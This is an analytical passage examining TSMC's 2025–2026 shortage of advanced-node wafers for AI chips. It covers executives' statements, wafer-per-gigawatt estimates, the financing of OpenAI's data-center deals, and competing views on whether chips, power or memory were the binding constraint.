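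All of this demand reached TSMC through Broadcom, whether Google ordered the TPUs or Anthropic bought racks directly from Broadcom. Broadcom also needed capacity for OpenAI's chip and for its own network switches. Its request to TSMC could therefore have combined several companies' needs, and an increase in the total would not show which of them wanted more. Google later reportedly cut its 2026 TPU production target.

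### What the cloud companies told investors

The largest cloud companies reported their third-quarter results in late October 2025, and Stratechery collected what their executives said about capacity.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand for the company's Azure cloud had "again exceeded supply across workloads", even though Microsoft had brought more capacity online. Anat Ashkenazi, Google's finance chief, said demand for TPUs and GPUs was strong and that she expected supply to remain tight in the fourth quarter and throughout 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it.

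Meta does not run a public cloud, so its demand for computing came from its own teams. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding that it could use more, especially in its core business. This demand depended on Meta's judgment that the extra computing would be profitable, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon could point to outside customers who were willing to pay.

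None of these statements separated chips from buildings and power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview around the same time that Microsoft was short of data-center space with power, not chips, and had chips in storage that it could not plug in. But in January, C.C. Wei said that a cloud company, which he did not name, had told him silicon was the bottleneck. Both can be true, because a company can run short of finished buildings in one quarter and chips in the next, or of each in different regions at the same time. The October statements are good evidence that the cloud companies wanted more computing capacity, but they don't show how many more wafers TSMC would have had to make.

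### From a gigawatt to wafers

A rough calculation can turn these plans into a number of wafers. The example below uses Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

**Power per GPU.** Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to support about 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts each. This figure includes each GPU's share of the power for the processors, switches and other equipment in the racks. But Nvidia stated the capacity in "IT-GW", which excludes cooling and electrical losses. Assuming these add 20%, each GPU needs 3.4 kilowatts, and a gigawatt of total power supports about 294,000 GPUs.

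Huang gave a higher count in September 2025, when he told CNBC that 10 gigawatts equaled 4 million to 5 million GPUs, according to *OpenAI and Nvidia's $100B AI plan*. That is 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or up to 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt. The Ohio figure is newer and more specific, so it is the central case here.

**Dies per GPU.** The calculation assumes that Rubin, like Blackwell, has two processor dies close to the maximum size of 858 square millimeters.

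**Dies per wafer.** The upper limit of 82 includes incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. A common approximation subtracts them:

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and S is the die's area. The result is 82 − 23, or about 60.

**Yield** is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. TSMC and Nvidia do not publish it. The central case assumes 70%, with a range of 50% to 90%. The upper end is possible because chip designers can often switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest.

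| | Fewest wafers | Central case | Most wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU, with overhead | 3.4 kW | 3.4 kW | 2 kW |
| GPUs per gigawatt | 294,000 | 294,000 | 500,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 54 | 42 | 30 |
| GPUs per wafer | 27 | 21 | 15 |
| Wafers for 1 GW | 11,000 | 14,000 | 33,000 |
| Wafers for 10 GW (Nvidia plan) | 109,000 | 140,000 | 333,000 |
| Wafers for 26 GW (all three plans) | 283,000 | 364,000 | 867,000 |

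For simplicity, the last row treats every accelerator as if it were a Rubin GPU. AMD makes the compute dies for its MI400 series, including the MI450, on N2, and OpenAI has not published the size of its own chip.

An estimate published by Chiam and colleagues implies that a gigawatt needs far more wafers, about 46,000. They calculated that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs if phone companies gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026. That is 6.4 GPUs per wafer, compared with 21 in the central case above.

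Low yield alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since even a 50% yield gives 15 GPUs per wafer. A more likely reason is that the table omits all the N3 chips in a Rubin system except the two main dies. If the SemiAnalysis figure includes those other chips, it is a better estimate of the TSMC capacity a gigawatt requires, and the central case above is closer to a minimum.

If AI chips take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026, as SemiAnalysis forecast, the 437,000 phone wafers are no more than about 40% of the total, so TSMC would make roughly 1.1 million N3 wafers that year, or somewhat more. OpenAI's 26 gigawatts would use about a third of a year's output in the central case and slightly more than a full year's at the SemiAnalysis rate. Spread evenly over four years, that is about 8% of N3's 2026 output each year in the central case, or 27% at the SemiAnalysis rate.

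The demand for 2026 was much smaller. OpenAI's first gigawatt of Nvidia systems needed 14,000 to 46,000 wafers, or about 1% to 4% of the year's N3 output. Anthropic's TPUs may have needed more. In the same SemiAnalysis example, a quarter of the phone wafers would make 1.5 million TPU v7 chips, so one million TPUs would take about 73,000 wafers, nearly 7% of the year's output. That is an upper estimate, since Anthropic might not take the full million and TSMC had made some TPUs in 2025. Still, this suggests that OpenAI's announcements, which got most of the attention, were not the main reason N3 was full in 2026. They mattered more for 2027 and later, when Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips to take 86% of N3 output.

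TSMC has not published its own estimate of its revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked Wei for that figure on TSMC's October 2025 call. Wei said customers put the total investment at about $50 billion per gigawatt, but he was "not ready to share" TSMC's part because customers take different approaches and a system now contains many chips rather than one.

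A shortage of TSMC's chips can hold up a $50 billion, one-gigawatt project, even though the available figures suggest that they make up a small part of its cost. Accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or a little over $20 billion, and Huang equated Nvidia's GPU shipments that year with 10 gigawatts. Even if all of that revenue had come from Nvidia, it would have been only about $2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the investment. The true figure for 2025 was lower because Google, AMD and others also bought accelerators, though Rubin wafers cost more than Blackwell's and the rest of the rack adds to the cost.

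### Whether the plans were firm

At Wei's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 26 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion. On the same TSMC call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs put the whole industry's 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at about $600 billion. OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year and used $2.5 billion in cash, according to media reports cited by ARY News. It would have to raise or borrow nearly all the money for these plans, or persuade other companies to build the data centers and rent them to it.

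Nvidia conceded much of this point in its August 2026 blog post, writing that leading AI developers were often growing faster than "their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". It presented this as a reason to help them, since they had customers and rapidly growing revenue but lacked the credit rating to sign for a site on their own.

Some of the announcements also described the same equipment. Adding up OpenAI's Nvidia plans as of August 2026 would give 23 gigawatts: 10 from the letter of intent, five from the February funding round and eight from Ohio. Nvidia's own total was about 12, or 16 with the whole Ohio site. Deals for data centers can also overlap with deals for chips. Fortune reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's deals for both already exceeded $1 trillion, but a data center and the chips inside it are parts of one project. The three chip agreements of 2025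 seem less likely to overlap. For example, OpenAI planned to put AMD's first gigawatt in a new facility, separate from the sites it had already announced. But OpenAI could have expected to shift purchases from one supplier to another if money or power ran short.

Critics called the deals circular financing because suppliers were, in their view, paying for their own sales. Under the original Nvidia plan, Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt. At the prices Nvidia gave for Ohio, that would have covered between a fifth and a little more than a quarter of the cost of the Nvidia equipment in each gigawatt. AMD's warrant works more like a rebate. If OpenAI earned all 160 million shares under the warrant and AMD's share price reached $600, they would be worth $96 billion. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the deal to bring "tens of billions of dollars" in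 revenue and to increase earnings per share. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost of the warrant by owning a smaller part of the company, but only after a very large rise in its value.

In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus, plus $350 billion in financing for chips, and critics again objected that the structure was circular, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The deal in August was smaller, with Nvidia providing up to $105 billion in support, according to Bloomberg.

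Nvidia denied that this was circular financing, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease." It said its guarantee covered only defined parts of the lease payments, the power payments and the site's later value, and that its exposure would fall as OpenAI paid. If OpenAI left, Nvidia could find another tenant for the site. This is a fair answer to the claim that the sales are fictitious, because someone would still be using the chips and the building. It does not address the worry that OpenAI can rent the building only because Nvidia, its chip supplier, has promised to cover part of the cost if OpenAI fails to pay. Nvidia would also have more trouble finding another tenant when AI computing is plentiful, which is when OpenAI would be most likely to leave.

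These objections apply much less to the demand TSMC faced for 2026. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had large profits from other businesses and were already using everything they built. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs were still rising, even though the chips were almost two generations old. Every smaller cloud company they asked had already rented out its small clusters. If customers had been ordering chips they did not need, rental prices for old GPUs would have been falling.

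TSMC could sell every extra wafer it made in 2026, but demand in later years was less certain. OpenAI's 26 gigawatts depended on money it would have to find between 2026 and 2030, and most of the chips would come in the second half of that period, the years that TSMC's new fabs would serve. TSMC therefore had to decide on new fabs using the least certain part of the forecast.

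## What TSMC said about the shortage in October and November 2025

C.C. Wei discussed the shortage with investors on October 16, 2025, with reporters on November 8, and at an industry dinner on November 20. He gave a figure only at the dinner, saying that TSMC's advanced-node capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use.

### The October earnings call

Wei told analysts on the October call that AI demand was stronger than TSMC had thought three months earlier. The company had forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-40s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether that forecast still held, Wei said growth now looked a little better than that. He called the numbers "insane" and promised an update in early 2026.

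Hariharan also asked how much CoWoS packaging capacity TSMC would add in 2026. Wei gave no number, but said "frontend and backend capacity is very tight", meaning both wafer production and packaging, and that TSMC was working very hard to narrow the gap between demand and supply. He mentioned this gap several times but never said how large it was, and the transcript contains no ratio of demand to capacity.

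On the same call, TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $32.2 billion to $33.4 billion. The midpoint was about 1% below third-quarter revenue, despite very strong demand. The most likely reason is that TSMC was already selling nearly all the advanced wafers it could make, though seasonal changes in phone orders may also have contributed.

### Jensen Huang's request for wafers

On November 7, Huang toured TSMC's 3-nanometer fab in Tainan and had dinner with Wei and other TSMC executives. The next day he attended the company's sports day in Hsinchu, where both men spoke to reporters. Reuters reported that Wei said Huang had "asked for wafers" but that the number was confidential. The Information reported that Wei said Huang had come to ask for more chips, and that Huang, standing next to him, replied, "Yes!" The Edge Singapore reported that Huang also said he had asked TSMC for more supplies.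 Nvidia's request was therefore public two months before The Information wrote about it.

According to Chen and Chen (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia must run very fast*, Huang returned to Taiwan on November 27, reportedly to see TSMC's founder, Morris Chang. The exchange with Wei took place during the earlier visit.

Huang said Nvidia needed wafers for central processors, networking chips and switches as well as for Blackwell GPUs. According to Taipei Times (2025), he also said he had seen Rubin chips on the production line. The request therefore probably covered N3 as well as the older process used for Blackwell. He said TSMC was "doing a very good job supporting us on wafers".

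Neither company disclosed a volume, but JPMorgan's analysts reported that Nvidia asked TSMC to raise N3 production to 160,000 wafers a month, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. The analysts expected TSMC to reach no more than 140,000 to 145,000 by the end of 2026. The 160,000 appears to be a target for the whole node, since Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm and others had also reserved N3 capacity. If so, Nvidia wanted N3 output to be 10% to 14% higher than the analysts thought possible, which is a serious shortage for a chip company but far smaller than a threefold one.

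### The awards dinner on November 20

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, gave its 2025 Robert N. Noyce Award to Wei and Mark Liu, his predecessor as chairman. In his speech, Wei said advanced capacity was "not enough, not enough, still not enough". He joked that he had thought of wearing a T-shirt reading "No more wafers". In the same speech, he estimated that capacity was about three times short of AI demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls 'about three times short' of AI demand* (2025).

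Broadcom's Hock Tan was there too. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Temperature Check*, wrote that Tan presented the award and ended with "Just give us more wafers", which got a loud laugh. Tom's Hardware named AMD's Lisa Su as the presenter instead. Su took part in an on-stage conversation with the two winners, which may explain the disagreement. Tan was joking, but Broadcom was also privately asking TSMC for more capacity around that time.

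Hutcheson also reported that Wei, who described enormous demand that evening, voiced concern that AI was overheated. The two views are compatible, because TSMC would need to find customers for any new fab years later.

The three-times figure is sometimes wrongly dated to October. I-Connect007's *TSMC's Dr. C.C. Wei and Dr. Mark Liu* (2025) shows that the trade group had announced the date of the dinner in advance, and news reports of the figure followed on November 24 and 25. The mistake may come from later summaries. In January 2026, for example, TechSpot wrote that Wei had "recently told investors" that TSMC could meet only a third of demand for its most advanced chips. Readers would naturally look for that statement in the October earnings call, but Wei didn't make it there.

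### What "three times short" could mean

The reports word the shortage differently. Tom's Hardware described capacity as roughly three times short of what customers planned to consume. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, wrote in *TSMC Reportedly Plans 2-nm Boost in Taiwan with Three New Fabs* (2025) that demand exceeded capacity by three times.

Wei may have meant that demand is three times capacity, in which case TSMC can supply a third of what customers want. He may instead have meant that the shortfall alone is three times capacity, in which case demand is four times capacity and TSMC can supply a quarter. The first is the more natural interpretation of a casual remark and matches TechSpot's "a third", but his exact meaning is uncertain.

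Wei did not name any nodes, but he was more likely thinking of AI chips, or of N3 and N2, than of all the advanced nodes, from 7 nanometers down. Advanced nodes brought in 74% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or very roughly $90 billion at an annual rate. If demand for them was three times capacity, customers wanted another $180 billion of advanced chips a year. TSMC's accelerator revenue for all of 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so if AI companies accounted for all of the unmet demand, they wanted about ten times as much as they were getting, which is hard to believe. TSMC had also talked of converting some 7-nanometer capacity to newer processes, as an analyst noted on the October call, and it would be unlikely to do that if demand for that node was three times capacity.

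The figure also seems to describe plans rather than firm orders. Deep News' *TSMC CEO* (2025) attributed it to major clients' product roadmaps and growth projections. A roadmap lists the chips a company hopes to sell over several years, but it doesn't commit the company to buying wafers.

Wei compared TSMC's existing capacity with future consumption, but none of the reports gives a year for that consumption. TSMC forecast that accelerator sales would grow 45% a year, which would triple them in three years (1.45³ ≈ 3.05). If Wei meant consumption in 2028, "three times short" would largely restate the growth TSMC already expected. It would not mean that TSMC was turning away orders for two of every three wafers in November 2025.

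Other estimates of the shortage are much smaller. In *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, the analysis firm Creative Strategies put the wafer deficit at 20% to 25% of unconstrained demand in early 2026. The firm called its estimate "possibly conservative" and said TSMC could use three or four more fabs just to meet current demand. The table converts each estimate to the same scale.

| Estimate | Demand if capacity is 100 | Share of demand that TSMC can meet |
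|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported N3 request, against output expected by the end of 2026 | 110–114 | 88–91% |
| Creative Strategies | 125–133 | 75–80% |
| Wei, if demand is three times capacity | 300 | 33% |
| Wei, if the shortfall is three times capacity | 400 | 25% |

The estimates cover different nodes and periods, and the first row reflects one customer's request. The two lower estimates are still more useful for judging the shortage of early 2026, because both compare supply and demand at about the same time. Wei's remark is good evidence that customers' ambitions far exceeded the capacity TSMC had built, but it is not a reliable guide to how many more chips they would have bought that winter.

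### Why customers may ask for more than they need

Customers have a reason to order more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration its output. Suppose TSMC has 100 wafers, two customers each need 75, and TSMC divides the wafers in proportion to their orders.

| Situation | A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | Total orders compared with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order what they need | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 1.5 times |
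| A doubles its order | 150 | 75 | 67 | 33 | 2.25 times |
| B doubles its order too | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 3 times |

A gains by exaggerating, and B then has to exaggerate to get its share back. Each ends up with what it would have received if both had been honest, but orders now total three times capacity, while real need is only 1.5 times capacity. If TSMC built enough to fill those orders, it would have 300 wafers of capacity for customers who need 150. Both customers would also quickly drop their inflated orders once supply improved, because they would have no reason to keep them.

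A rich customer might also order too much to keep wafers from its rivals. Chen (2025) reported in *Why Is Jensen Huang Getting Nervous About TSMC’s 3nm Shortage?* that Huang was doing this by asking TSMC to lock in far more capacity than Nvidia needed. Chen's sources also said that he had tried the same with suppliers of packaging substrates, and one added that "none of them said yes". The sources are all unnamed, and Chen was wrong on at least one related point, expecting Rubin to launch in 2025. The claim is possible but unproven. Nvidia's sales grew so quickly in 2026 that an order that looked excessive in November 2025 might have looked sensible a year later.

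Several things limit how much customers exaggerate their needs to TSMC. TSMC does not publish how it allocates wafers, so it may not divide them strictly by order size, as the example assumes. Its checks on customers' plans and data centers help it spot implausible orders, and a customer that has paid in advance loses money if it doesn't need the wafers. These limits are weaker for a 2028 roadmap, which a customer can inflate with almost nothing to lose.

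On the October call, Wei dismissed the idea that customers were stockpiling chips early, saying that inventories were at a healthy seasonal level. But the question he was answering was mainly about consumer electronics. Low inventories also wouldn't rule out over-ordering, because a customer that orders 150 wafers and receives 50 has nothing left to store. The extra chips would pile up only after TSMC had enough capacity to deliver them.

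### How long a threefold gap would take to close

If demand starts at R times capacity, capacity grows at a yearly rate c and demand grows at a yearly rate d, the gap closes after

years = ln(R) / ln((1 + c) / (1 + d))

as long as capacity grows faster than demand. Suppose capacity grows 30% a year and demand does not grow at all. Starting from 100, capacity reaches 130 after one year, 169 after two, 220 after three and 286 after four, so it catches up with demand of 300 shortly after the fourth year. The table gives the result for other cases, always with capacity growing 30% a year.

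| Yearly growth in demand | Demand starts at 1.33 times capacity | Demand starts at 3 times capacity | Demand starts at 4 times capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 10% | 1.7 years | 6.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 20% | 3.6 years | 13.7 years | 17.3 years |
| 30% or more | Never | Never | Never |

The growth of demand soon matters more than the size of the initial gap. If demand began at three times capacity and grew 45% a year while capacity grew 30%, it would reach 4.6 times capacity after four years, even though TSMC would have nearly tripled its output. The 45% is TSMC's forecast for accelerator revenue, which includes higher prices and leaves out phones and PCs, so total demand for wafers would grow more slowly. The 30% is optimistic for the first two years, given how long a fab takes to build.

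Demand for computing can rise faster than demand for wafers. On the October call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs pointed out that the number of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than TSMC's AI revenue, and asked whether the gap would keep widening. Wei replied that newer nodes and better chip designs let each chip handle many more tokens. When Lu asked whether those improvements could keep up with exponential growth in tokens, Wei said, "Exactly," though he had just described capacity as very tight. His answer depends on customers not using the cheaper computing to run even more AI.

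TSMC had raised its 3-nanometer (N3) capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not fully meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). TSMC does not publish this figure, and estimates of it vary. At 160,000 a month, TSMC would make about 1.9 million N3 wafers a year, far more than the minimum of 1.1 million that the SemiAnalysis forecasts imply. But if TechNode and JPMorgan counted capacity in the same way, TSMC had reached the level Nvidia reportedly wanted well before the end of the year, and customers were already asking for more. In June, Wei again called that year's growth "insane", though this time he described supply as only "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

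## The January 2026 report and what confirmed it

Nvidia's request for more TSMC capacity was already public when The Information published "TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough" on January 14. The reporter, Qianer Liu, began with the November exchange in which C.C. Wei and Jensen Huang had confirmed the request. The article's new information was that Broadcom had also been asking for more capacity and that TSMC could not fully satisfy either company.

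### What The Information reported

Two people with direct knowledge of the discussions told Liu that Broadcom had "repeatedly asked" TSMC for additional capacity in recent months. They said TSMC had told Nvidia and Broadcom it could not give them as much as they wanted. Liu did not name the two people, who could have worked for TSMC or a customer. Either side might have had a reason to talk, because TSMC usually negotiates prices around January, as Brett Simpson of Arete Research mentioned on the next day's earnings call.

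Some coverage presented this as a refusal. Jain's (2026) headline, *TSMC Says 'No More' To Nvidia*, did so, although the article itself described TSMC's answer correctly. TechSpot wrote that TSMC had to say "no" to both companies. Newsquawk's summary for traders, *TSMC (TSM) can't make AI chips fast enough, according to The Information* (2026), kept to the original wording.

If a customer receives 100 wafers a month and asks for 150, TSMC falls short of the request whether it offers 140 or stays at 100. Broadcom's later results suggest that it did get considerably more wafers. Its AI chip revenue rose 143% to $10.8 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2026, and it forecast $16 billion for the third, according to BTW Media's *Broadcom and TSMC flag AI chip supply pressure*. TSMC made about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom's contract manufacturers produced in the first half of that fiscal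 year, so growth on this scale would have been very hard without more wafers from TSMC. Broadcom may have secured some of them through agreements it made before the requests in the report.

### What remained undisclosed

The Information's article is paywalled, so most readers know it from its free opening and other outlets' summaries. The table shows the basis for each detail.

| Detail | Basis |
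|---|---|
| Nvidia asked TSMC for more chips | Wei and Jensen Huang, on the record in November 2025 |
| Broadcom asked repeatedly | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
| TSMC could not give either company as much as it wanted | The same two people |
| TSMC uses customers' annual forecasts to allocate production | TechSpot's summary |
| TSMC was converting a plant in Japan to 2-nanometer production | TechSpot's summary |
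| Volumes, nodes and delivery dates requested | Not disclosed |
| Whether the companies wanted wafers, packaging or both | Not disclosed |
| How much extra capacity each company received | Not disclosed |

The missing delivery dates are especially important because TSMC could do little about a request for wafers in 2026 but could still build fabs to meet one for 2028. It is also unclear which of Broadcom's products needed the capacity. TechSpot wrote that it was for TPUs, which is likely, but Broadcom also had other chips to make.

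TechSpot's details may be unreliable, because the same article misattributed Wei's remark that capacity was about three times short. The day after The Information's report, Wei told investors that the technology in TSMC's second Japanese fab would depend on customers' needs and market conditions, which neither confirmed nor ruled out the 2-nanometer plan.

The same week, Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* cited unnamed sources who said that Apple, long TSMC's dominant customer, now had to fight for capacity too. Culpium asked TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, whether Nvidia had become the largest customer, and he replied, "We don't discuss that."

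### The January 15 earnings call

TSMC held its earnings call the day after the report. Wei confirmed the shortage, telling analysts that "the capacity is very tight" and that TSMC would have to work extremely hard in 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap with demand. He did not discuss Nvidia's or Broadcom's requests, and nobody mentioned the report.

TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at $52 billion to $56 billion, 27% to 37% more than it spent in 2025. It also raised its forecast for annual growth in AI accelerator revenue between 2024 and 2029, from the mid-40s percent in October to the mid-to-high 50s. At 45% a year, revenue in 2029 would be 6.4 times the 2024 level (1.45⁵), and at 57% it would be 9.5 times (1.57⁵), so TSMC had raised its implied forecast for 2029 by about half in three months.

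Wei based his confidence partly on months of conversations with the cloud companies. One told him that AI was helping its social media and software businesses attract more customers. When Laura Chen, an analyst at Citigroup, asked whether TSMC considered the supply of electricity for data centers, Wei said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, which TSMC needs for its own expansion. He said a cloud company had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should ignore the other constraints until TSMC had solved that one. Later in the call, Wei himself said that the bottleneck was still TSMC's wafer supply and not yet power.

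The cloud company's message is weak evidence, because a buyer that wants more fabs has an incentive to tell Wei that nothing else is limiting it. Wei also had something to gain, since investors like to hear that a company can sell everything it makes. The budget is more persuasive because TSMC would lose a lot of money if Wei were wrong, but it mainly shows what he expected for 2028 and 2029.

TSMC's operations are better evidence of a shortage. The company was converting N5 capacity to N3 and moving fab schedules forward, and its gross margin had risen to 62.3%, partly because its fabs were busier. It expected overall use of its fabs to rise only moderately further in 2026, but that forecast covers all nodes, so it could include spare capacity for older chips that Nvidia couldn't use.

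### Why the new budget came too late for 2026

Wei expected the new budget to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only "a little bit" in 2027, because new fabs take a long time to build.

TSMC has to put up the building, install and test the machines, and then increase production as engineers find and fix defects. The table applies Wei's construction and ramp-up times to a fab begun in January 2026.

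| Stage | Time needed | Earliest completion | Latest completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the fab | 2 to 3 years | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Ramp up to full production | 1 to 2 more years | January 2029 | January 2031 |

The small contribution in 2027 could come only from projects already under way. If TSMC has a finished building, as it did in Arizona, it can use the 2026 money to buy machines and start production in 2027. But accelerators take months to process and package, so chips from some wafers started late in 2027 would not reach data centers until 2028.

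Most new capacity in 2026 therefore had to come from earlier spending. TSMC's depreciation gives a rough idea of how much of it was coming online, since companies normally start depreciating equipment when they put it into use. TSMC expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of N2. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUs needed N3, so much of the new equipment would not help them directly.

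Simpson asked whether supply and demand would come closer to balance in 2027. Wei said he hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029, and that until then TSMC would concentrate on getting more output from its existing fabs. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs suggested that TSMC might spend $200 billion over the next three years, but Wendell Huang said only that spending would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the previous three.

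Ben Thompson doubted that even this would be enough. He pointed out in Stratechery that TSMC's budget was growing by 32% at its midpoint, more slowly than the cloud companies' capital spending, and concluded that TSMC was holding back AI more than ever. The comparison gives his conclusion some support, but cloud companies also pay for land, buildings and memory, so their budgets can grow faster than their need for wafers.

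### Nvidia and Broadcom speak publicly

On January 31, Jensen Huang hosted Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers at a dinner in Taipei. Afterwards, he told reporters that TSMC would have to work very hard that year because "I need a lot of wafers". He laughed as he said it, according to the Taipei Times, and praised TSMC's work. Wei posed for pictures with Huang but did not answer questions.

Jensen Huang also talked about the next ten years, and news outlets reported this part in different ways:

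- **Taipei Times** quoted him as saying that TSMC would likely increase its capacity by "much more than 100 percent" over the decade.
- Focus Taiwan's *AI demand could more than double TSMC capacity* (2026) reported that Nvidia alone would need more than twice as many wafers in the coming years.
- **The South China Morning Post**, in an article excerpted by the blog climateerinvest (2026), reported that Nvidia alone could require TSMC to more than double its capacity in the next decade.

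The last two claims imply very different increases in Nvidia's demand. If TSMC has 100 units of capacity and Nvidia uses 20, doubling Nvidia's use would take 20 more units, and TSMC would have to grow by 20%. For Nvidia alone to require TSMC to double, it would need 100 more units, for a total of 120, or six times what it uses now. The direct quotation supports neither claim about Nvidia's share, so the safest interpretation is that Jensen Huang expected TSMC to more than double in size and Nvidia to account for much of the growth.

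Doubling over ten years also takes growth of only about 7% a year. TSMC had just forecast that its revenue would grow by nearly 25% a year through 2029, though part of that would come from higher prices. His statement that Nvidia needed many wafers "this year" is more relevant to the shortage, but he didn't say how many.

Broadcom spoke more bluntly in public on March 24, when Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing, told reporters that TSMC was "hitting" its production limits. Lee (2026), in *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck*, quoted him as saying that the shortage had "choked the supply chain in 2026", although TSMC would be increasing capacity into 2027. He said he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite" until a few years earlier. TSMC did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

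Ramachandran worked in Broadcom's Physical Layer Products division, which makes chips for network connections, so he may not have been describing TPU supply. He also said lasers were in short supply and printed circuit boards had become an "unexpected" bottleneck. His remarks show that TSMC's limits were affecting Broadcom, but they do not confirm what Broadcom had asked for before January.

They also seem to conflict with what Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had recently told investors. He said the company had secured leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates for 2026 through 2028, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026). Broadcom may have secured enough for its planned sales but wanted more, or it may have had enough for TPUs but not for its other chips. The supply it secured is also not guaranteed. Broadcom warned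 in its quarterly filing that TSMC could change its priorities or raise prices, as BTW Media reported, although companies routinely list such risks.

### Chips, electricity or memory

The best evidence against Wei's view was Satya Nadella's remark in the fall of 2025 that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. TechRadar quoted him as saying the company lacked "warm shells to plug into", which Techzine explained are data-center buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. Nadella was describing Microsoft's own operations, so his account is more direct than a message relayed by Wei. But he was talking about chips that had already arrived. Wafers ordered that winter would become accelerators many months later, when Microsoft might have more buildings ready.

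Elon Musk, who was building data centers for his own AI company, said in an interview on January 6 that TSMC was right to worry about making too many chips, because power, transformers and cooling would become the limit, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC worried about chip oversupply* (2026). At Davos later that month, he called electrical power the limiting factor for AI and predicted that the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on "very soon—maybe even later this year", as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought China did not have this problem.

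Musk's prediction is compatible with Wei's "not yet" because Musk was mostly describing the near future. Musk's view of chips was also somewhat mixed. On TSMC's January call, Lu mentioned that Musk had been talking about a "chip wall".

Other evidence that power and buildings held back data centers came later in the year. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argued that the United States had enough electricity but had trouble getting it to data centers. This makes Wei's remark about "abundant" American power less reassuring, because a surplus in one region does not help a building in another. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that up to half of the capacity planned for the year could be delayed. Still, a delayed building leaves chips idle only if its owner already has them. If developers had planned space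 for twice as many accelerators as TSMC could supply, they could have lost half of that space and still had room for every chip.

The rising rents for Nvidia's old Hopper GPUs could result from a shortage of either new chips or powered buildings, since both make working computers scarce. Unused chips and canceled orders would be better evidence of a power shortage. Microsoft had some unused chips, but Nvidia kept increasing its commitments to buy supply during 2026, which suggests it did not expect its customers as a group to stop ordering.

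Chiam and colleagues thought packaging and data-center power had been the main constraints earlier in the AI boom, but that by March the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". This supports Wei's view for early 2026, though their "silicon" includes memory as well as TSMC's wafers.

Memory was the next-biggest constraint in their analysis. Jensen Huang had also told reporters in Taipei that "we need a lot of memory this year", according to PC Gamer. Nvidia's move from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra and Rubin increased the high-bandwidth memory in each GPU by 50%. Meanwhile, memory makers had less reason to switch production to it, because ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so.

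Based on the SemiAnalysis figures, a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to about 32% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. High-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so memory makers could produce only roughly 8% to 11% more of it by converting all the freed capacity. Other servers would also compete for that capacity. A much larger increase in TSMC's output would have left many processor dies without enough memory.

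### How several limits can apply at once

A company can run an accelerator only if it has both the finished chip and a powered place to put it. In the following invented example, the two companies together have exactly as many chips as places.

| | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators it can buy | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Accelerators its powered buildings can hold | 110 | 70 | 180 |
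| Accelerators it can run | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Increase if each gets 20 more accelerators | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Increase if each gets room for 20 more | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose one company is short of chips and another is short of powered buildings. Each would be right about its own bottleneck but could not generalize from it to the whole industry. A cloud company that had planned its electricity supply five or six years ahead, like the one Wei described, would be short of chips. Microsoft appears to have been short of powered buildings in the fall of 2025, at least in some places.

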